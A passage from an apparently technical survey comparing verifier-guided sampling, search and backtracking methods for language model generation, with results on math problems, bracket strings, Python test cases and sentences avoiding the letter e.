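Sampling gave the highest accuracy with all four base models. It beat DVTS by 7 to 9 points with the general-purpose Llama models and by about 2 points with the models specialised in mathematics. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the differences were one or two problems. Puri and colleagues report that DVTS needed 4 to 16 times the budget to match their method. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, DVTS needed 128 solutions to match 8 particles.

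The comparison does not isolate the effect of random choice. Some of the gain may come from the particle method's ability to replace a poor partial solution with a copy of any other, which DVTS cannot do across its separate searches. The accuracy figures also depend on how one answer is chosen from the completed solutions, so they do not measure selection during generation alone. The budget counts only generated solutions and omits the verifier's computation, which is considerable when a 7-billion-parameter verifier scores the output of a 1-billion-parameter model.

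In a smaller test on 100 problems, the researchers compared several verifiers as the number of particles increased. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gave the best results overall. EurusPRM-Stage2 did relatively poorly with few particles but matched it at the largest budgets. This is consistent with the theory, since more particles give good partial solutions more chances to survive low scores. However, one case does not show that more particles can make up for every weak verifier.

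### When guided search loses to repeated sampling

A larger budget can also remove the advantage of guidance. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared a search that keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as base models and tested two types of verifier. One estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer, as a learned value does, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

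They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. The next table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, between guided search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath with the first type of verifier. The problems come from MATH500, which grades difficulty from 1 to 5.

| Problems | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
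| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, when training used only levels 1 to 4 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Guidance helped when the program produced only one solution, but with 32 solutions, repeated sampling did better at every level. Guided search fell furthest behind on hard and unfamiliar problems, where a search method would be most useful. The gap was even larger with verifiers that judged individual steps, at 37.8 points on Level 5. On GSM8K, which has easier school problems, guided search fell behind by about 5 to 10 points.

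The comparison gave the search more computation than repeated sampling. The search drew eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept, so it had to draw 256 candidates at each step to finish 32 solutions. With the same number of generated tokens, repeated sampling could have drawn several times as many complete solutions.

Coverage, however, assumes that someone can recognise the correct solution among the 32. Without an exact checker, a vote or a verifier has to choose, and it may miss some of the extra correct solutions. This is one reason the result does not contradict that of Wang and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of the answer that won the vote.

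To find out why the search failed, Yu and colleagues examined a search that drew 64 candidates at each step and kept eight. They completed each candidate four times on GSM8K and 16 times on the harder problems, and called it valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, at some step the verifier ranked every valid candidate below the top eight. In the rest, the base model had not produced a valid candidate.

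Once the search has discarded every valid path, later steps only extend mistaken ones. For example, if this happens at 5% of steps, a ten-step solution survives with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and the search fails on the other 40% of problems even if the base model could have solved them. Repeated sampling doesn't discard partial solutions, so each new attempt is another chance to solve the problem. The search loses every valid path more often on hard problems, because they have fewer valid candidates and a few scoring errors are enough to remove them all.

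Drawing more candidates did not solve the problem. In a test of the first step alone, as the pool grew to as many as 256 candidates, it contained a valid path for more problems, but the verifier's success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or declined. Block best-of-N similarly lost accuracy in the bracket task when the pool grew from 8 candidates to 32. Keeping more partial solutions at each step narrowed the gap, but it remained large even when the search kept 16.

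### Allowing for uncertain scores

One remedy is to give the search an estimate of how reliable each score is. A low score is good evidence against a piece of text if the verifier was trained on enough similar examples, but otherwise it may only reflect the lack of them.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) build such a method in a second paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*. They train a verifier that gives a range of plausible values for each partial solution, then select candidates with a version of Thompson sampling. In its basic form, Thompson sampling draws one value at random from each candidate's range and keeps the candidates with the highest draws. A candidate with a mediocre but uncertain score therefore sometimes survives, while one with a reliably low score seldom does. Sampling in proportion to the score, by contrast, treats a reliable 0.3 and an unreliable 0.3 alike.

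On GSM8K with 16 solutions, the method raised coverage to 90.5%, from 85.8% with conventional value-guided search, leaving about a third fewer problems unsolved. Conventional search falls behind repeated sampling at larger budgets, so this gain does not by itself show that the method beats repeated sampling. GSM8K is also the easier of the two datasets on which the researchers had found this problem, and the losses there were smaller to begin with.

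*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates a verifier's uncertainty by scoring the same text several times with random parts of the verifier switched off. If the scores vary widely, the verifier is probably unsure. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then decides where to spend more computation. The paper reports that verifiers are both more uncertain and less reliable on reasoning that differs from their training data, which agrees with the larger losses on unfamiliar problems.

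They also prove, in their theoretical model, that the total regret of standard search grows in proportion to the amount of searching, while a strategy that accounts for uncertainty can make it grow more slowly. Such a strategy depends on informative uncertainty estimates. If a verifier consistently gives a correct path a low score, repeated scoring will show little variation, so the estimated uncertainty will be low and the search may still discard the path.

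## Tests on language models: erasing and regenerating text

Once a search has discarded every valid partial solution, drawing more candidates cannot help. A sampler that can erase text may still recover if the verifier detects the mistake and the base model then writes something better. Researchers have tested this with a fixed rule that erases a set number of tokens whenever the verifier's score is low, and with VGB's random walk.

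### A fixed rule for erasing

In the method of Botta and colleagues, the user sets a stride (how many tokens to erase at a time) and a quota (how many erasures to allow per output). Generation then works as follows:

1. The base model draws the next token, and the verifier scores the text that ends in it.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the sampler keeps the token and continues.
3. If the score is below the threshold and some of the quota is left, the sampler erases the last few tokens, including the new one.
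4. It fills the erased positions with the base model's most probable token each time, without checking the verifier in between.
5. Ordinary sampling then resumes. Once the quota is used up, the sampler ignores the verifier.

The researchers chose the most probable tokens in step 4 because their bracket model made more mistakes after unusual text. Rewriting with likely tokens should give the model more familiar text to continue from.

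This choice affects the output distribution. Suppose the next token is x with probability 50%, y with 30% and z with 20%, only z is wrong, and the stride is one. The sampler replaces every z with x, so it writes x 70% of the time, but the target probability of x is 62.5%.

A stride of one also fails if the most probable token is wrong, because the sampler erases that token and then writes it again. The next check comes one token later, when erasing one token no longer removes the mistake. A longer stride gives the sampler a chance to write different tokens before that position.

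### Brackets: a few tokens from the end

Botta and colleagues first tested the rule on strings of 32 brackets. The prompts contained mostly the bracket type that was rare in the base model's training data. Each prompt was 25 to 31 brackets long, so the model had at most seven left to write.

In one test, the model was started just before a point where it had previously made a mistake, and it completed 33% of the strings correctly. Forcing it to erase one bracket before continuing raised this to 37%, while erasing two raised it to 44%, four to 59% and eight to 79%. However, erasing eight brackets always removes part of the original prompt, since the model had written at most seven. Some of the gain may therefore come from replacing an unusual opening with a more typical one, which a sampler could not do with a real user's prompt.

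When the trained verifier decided where to erase, accuracy rose with both settings:

| Quota | Stride 2 | Stride 4 | Stride 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 46% | 63% | 76% |
| 4 | 52% | 76% | 92% |

The verifier mostly flagged sensible places to erase. When the base model continued from the same points without erasing, it completed only about 30% to 50% of the strings correctly. But these points came from the same collection of mistakes that the researchers had used to build the verifier's training data.

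A test on 10,000 new prompts gives a better idea of the benefit. With ordinary sampling, backtracking with a quota of four and a stride of four reduced the average number of errors from 462 to 200. Nucleus sampling, a standard technique that ignores the least likely tokens, cut the errors to 240 without any verifier, and adding backtracking reduced them to 179. Avoiding unlikely tokens therefore achieves much of what backtracking does on this task with less computation, although the two methods work better together.

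The greedy rewriting was essential here. When the sampler redrew the erased tokens in the ordinary way, it made 246 errors, no better than nucleus sampling without backtracking. This may be because the verifier then checks every redrawn token, so the sampler can use up its quota sooner.

The quota of four erasures also limited the sampler. It had used all four in each of the 225 remaining mistakes analyzed, even though it had no more than seven brackets to write. All but three of the mistakes were wrong closing brackets. In the 23 cases listed in detail, the wrong token was always the base model's most probable one, which greedy rewriting is poorly suited to correct.

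Backtracking did not noticeably reduce variety. An average of 5.5 out of ten completions per prompt were distinct, about the same as with nucleus sampling (5.5) and ordinary sampling (5.8).

### Python test cases with CodeLlama

Botta and colleagues then applied the rule to CodeLlama, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt showed the list-append function from the earlier example and asked for eight test cases. They used ten function names and ran each ten times, for a total of 800 requested test cases. The score was the number of distinct correct test cases divided by 800. Always choosing the most probable token scored only 0.013, because the model kept repeating itself.

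As in the bracket test, the verifier was a single linear layer. An output could run to 384 tokens but the quota was only four erasures, so the researchers saved them for clear mistakes by rejecting text only when the verifier's score was below 0.1. For block best-of-N, each block was one line of code. The table compares the methods under the sampling settings that worked best for the base model alone. The averages come from five repetitions.

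| Method | Score | Standard error | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.660 | 0.042 | 38,231 |
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 0.714 | 0.011 | 39,443 |
| Backtracking, random scores | 0.663 | 0.027 | not listed |
| Backtracking, exact rule-based checker | 0.719 | 0.022 | not listed |
| Block best-of-N, 2 candidates | 0.684 | 0.038 | 39,364 |
| Block best-of-N, 4 candidates | 0.623 | 0.036 | 65,496 |
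| Block best-of-N, 8 candidates | 0.559 | 0.038 | 122,933 |

Backtracking scored highest among the practical methods, but its lead over the base model and two-candidate block selection was small compared with the standard errors. Five repetitions are too few to rank the top three reliably.

The disadvantage of large candidate pools is clearer. In the Python test, drawing eight candidates per line used three times as many tokens as backtracking and scored lower than using no verifier. The Python score combines accuracy with variety, so it does not show which fell. In Rohatgi and colleagues' bracket task, block best-of-N lost variety as the pool grew.

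Backtracking adds few tokens to an output, at most 16 from four erasures of four tokens each. The comparison slightly favoured block selection because it stopped once it had written the requested test cases, while the other methods usually continued with irrelevant text up to the token limit. Botta and colleagues make no claim about elapsed time.

The gains were larger when the base model made more mistakes. With no tokens excluded, backtracking raised the score from 0.504 to 0.639, and from 0.269 to 0.440 at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Both results are still below the 0.660 that the base model reached without backtracking when its sampling settings were well chosen. It therefore makes sense to tune the sampling settings before testing what backtracking adds.

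The evidence for backtracking was stronger with misleading prompts, in which the researchers gave the append function a name that suggests a different operation, such as `add` or `exp`. The base model's score fell from 0.660 to 0.606, while the score with backtracking hardly changed (0.714 to 0.710). With the misleading names, backtracking therefore scored about 0.10 higher than the base model, a difference more than twice its standard error.

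The result with random scores shows that erasing at arbitrary places does not help. The exact checker did hardly better than the trained verifier, so verifier errors did not limit performance on this task. The experiment shows that a good verifier and occasional erasures can work together, but it provides little evidence about whether backtracking can compensate for a poor verifier.

More elaborate versions did not improve the score. Verifiers with two to eight layers detected mistakes slightly better than the single-layer verifier, but using them gave scores between 0.684 and 0.699. Raising the quota from four to ten lowered the score to 0.692 with the trained verifier and barely changed it with the exact checker. Greedy rewriting, which was very important for brackets, made almost no difference here (0.714 with it and 0.711 without).

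The paper also reports that the score drops from 0.714 to 0.622 when the stride grows from four to ten, but most of that drop probably comes from a change in sampling setting rather than the longer stride. In the full results, the 0.622 appears under a different sampling setting from the 0.714, and a stride of four reached only 0.639 there.

### VGB on test cases

In their slides on this work, Botta and colleagues list two open questions: what can be proved when the verifier is imperfect, and how to keep the correct outputs in the right proportions. The theory behind VGB addresses both. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on a similar Python task with the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared it with token-level guided sampling but not with the fixed erasing rule, so these experiments don't show which kind of backtracking works better.

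Each prompt asked for one test case within 32 tokens. The researchers trained the verifier on completions of 50,000 prompts. Both samplers used the exact final reward at the last position, so the comparison covers only how correct outputs were distributed. For each method, the researchers drew 1,000 test cases and compared them with 1,000 from the target distribution.

VGB matched the target distribution of list lengths in the test cases more closely than token-level sampling did. Its error was 69.8 (standard error 8.0), compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for token-level sampling. The difference is about twice its standard error, so the advantage is probably real, but not certain. Random variation alone would cause part of each error.

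The two methods differed little on the other two measures. Token-level sampling was slightly closer to the target in how often the lists contained strings instead of integers, but the gap was within the standard error. The share of distinct final lists was 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for token-level sampling, both lower than in samples from the target. The number of repetitions is 20 in the table's caption but ten in the appendix. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison above, which relies on the published standard errors.

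Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that lists of some lengths are harder to write correctly than others, which would bias a sampler that cannot backtrack. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

VGB's modest gain probably required much more computation than token-level sampling. With an accurate verifier, VGB would make about 32², or 1,024, moves on average to write 32 tokens, compared with 32 for token-level sampling. By this estimate, VGB needs around 30 times as many scores per output.

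### What the verifier reads

On this task, VGB was consistently more accurate than token-level sampling when the verifier was trained on the base model's activations averaged over all the tokens so far. The advantage disappeared when Rohatgi and colleagues trained the verifier on only the last token's activations.

In principle, the last token's activations can carry information about the whole text, because the model uses them to predict what comes next. The researchers suggest that in practice these activations mostly reflect recent tokens. That would be a serious problem for VGB. If the score drops when the model makes a mistake but recovers after five more plausible tokens, the walk is unlikely to go back. Averaging the activations over all tokens keeps some trace of the mistake for longer.

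The fixed rule may be less sensitive to this problem. Botta and colleagues' verifier also uses the representation at the last position, and it came close to an exact checker on their Python task. But it only has to give a low score soon after the model makes a mistake, because a single low score causes several tokens to be erased. VGB removes one token at a time, so the scores have to stay low all the way back to the mistake.

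The finding comes from three repetitions on one task with one base model. It doesn't establish a general rule about verifier inputs, but it shows that a developer could implement backtracking correctly and still see no benefit because of the input given to the verifier.

### Sentences without the letter e

VGB can also work with a verifier that needs no training. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a one-sentence story without the letter e. An output received a reward if its 32 tokens contained no e and the model did not end the text early. The base model succeeded in six of 10,000 attempts, so whole-output rejection would require generating about 53,000 tokens per accepted sentence.

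A simple approach, known as locally constrained decoding, is to block every token that contains an e. The output never breaks the rule, but the model can begin a word or sentence that it can't finish well without an e. One sentence in the experiment contains "hamburgars" because the model had almost finished the word when it needed the e. A different food would have been better, but the sampler could not go back and change the word.

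The hand-set verifier gives a score of 0 to any text that contains an e. For other texts, it multiplies together one factor of $\alpha$ for each token still to be written:

$$\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) = \alpha^{H-h}.$$

This has no effect on token-level sampling, because all permitted next tokens get the same score. It does affect how often VGB erases. If the base model's next token is acceptable with probability $p$, the rule for VGB's moves gives

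$$\Pr(\text{erase}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + p}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the walk erases in 38% of its moves when $p$ is 0.8 and in 91% when $p$ is 0.05. It therefore tends to back out of corners. The verifier checks only the spelling rule, so the information about corners comes from the base model's probabilities.

The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5. A success rate of six in 10,000 over 32 tokens corresponds to an average $p$ of about 0.79, so an $\alpha$ near that would match the true value best on average. All the tested settings are lower, which makes the walk erase less and finish sooner. If every position had the average $p$, the walk would take about 40 moves at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 140 at 0.5, compared with more than 1,000 with accurate values.

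To compare quality, the researchers paired 1,000 sentences from each method and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which sentence in each pair was more coherent. They randomised the order within each pair because a judge may favour one position. They also measured the probability that a larger Qwen model assigned to each sentence. VGB did better on both measures across a broad range of $\alpha$. Its win rate was higher in tests with 16 tokens than with 8, and about the same with 32 as with 16. Its advantage in probability grew more clearly with length.

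These measures assess the quality of the sentences, but not whether they follow the target distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues did not compare the sentences with exact samples from that distribution, so the test supports VGB as a way to avoid awkward text but does not show how much variety it preserves.

Token-level sampling could also take many steps. At some points, the base model put nearly all of its probability on tokens containing an e, so the sampler had to keep drawing until an acceptable one appeared. One 16-token output took 148,251 steps, which alone adds about 148 steps to the average for a set of 1,000 outputs. To avoid such long waits, the researchers tested a second version of the baseline that simply restarts the sentence when all 32 candidates are unacceptable.

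### Erasing anywhere in the output

Ordinary language models write from left to right, so VGB can correct an early mistake only by erasing everything after it. Masked diffusion models start with every position hidden and fill in the positions in any order. In the random walk of *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, a move either reveals a hidden token or hides one already written, wherever it is. If the third of 32 brackets is wrong, the walk can hide that bracket and leave the other 31 in place.

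The extension has to correct for the number of ways an output can be partly filled. For 20 tokens, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten are visible, but only one way for all 20 to be visible. Without a correction, the walk would spend nearly all its time on half-finished outputs, and the paper proves that this direct version of VGB converges exponentially slowly. The paper therefore weights each move according to how many tokens are visible, which balances revealing and hiding. The number of steps then grows with the square of the length, as in the original VGB.

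A second setting controls which token the walk hides. At zero, the walk picks a visible token at random. At higher values, it is more likely to hide a token whose removal raises the score of the remaining text, since that token is probably the problem. A moderate value worked best in tests because it targeted mistakes while allowing other changes.

The paper includes a control that reveals tokens guided by the learned value but never hides them again. This is the masked-diffusion counterpart of token-level guided sampling, and comparing the walk with this control helps separate the effects of erasing and guidance. With the same amount of compute, the momentum version of the walk earned higher rewards than both the control and best-of-N on tasks including Sudoku and small-molecule design. The gains were largest on harder tasks, where the unguided model was less accurate.

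The walk can also start from a finished but faulty output and repair it. On bracket strings, this reached nearly perfect accuracy in far fewer moves than left-to-right VGB, with or without momentum. This is fair evidence that being able to erase anywhere helps, though left-to-right erasing is at its worst on this kind of task. The researchers also report better DNA and protein sequences with less computation than methods that do not edit.

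According to the paper, each step takes as much computation as an ordinary generation step, up to a small constant factor, because the program considers only a short list of positions to reveal or hide and a limited number of tokens for each. The tests mostly measure reward, so they do not show whether the practical version preserves the target distribution. They also use structured tasks such as puzzles and molecules, and the method does not apply directly to models that write from left to right.

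### Search for the best answer, and models that learn to go back

Some backtracking methods aim only for a high reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues point out that such methods may lose the base model's variety. They place *Improving Test-Time Search for LLMs with Backtracking Against In-Context Value Verifiers* by Singh and colleagues (2025) in this group.

Some developers train the language model itself to backtrack. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by Qin and colleagues (2025) compares this kind of sequential search with drawing several solutions in parallel. Rohatgi and colleagues treat trained backtracking as a separate question from their own. Training changes the base model, and the decision to go back then depends on what the model has learned instead of on an external verifier's score. Results on trained backtracking therefore give only indirect evidence about VGB or the fixed erasing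 rule.
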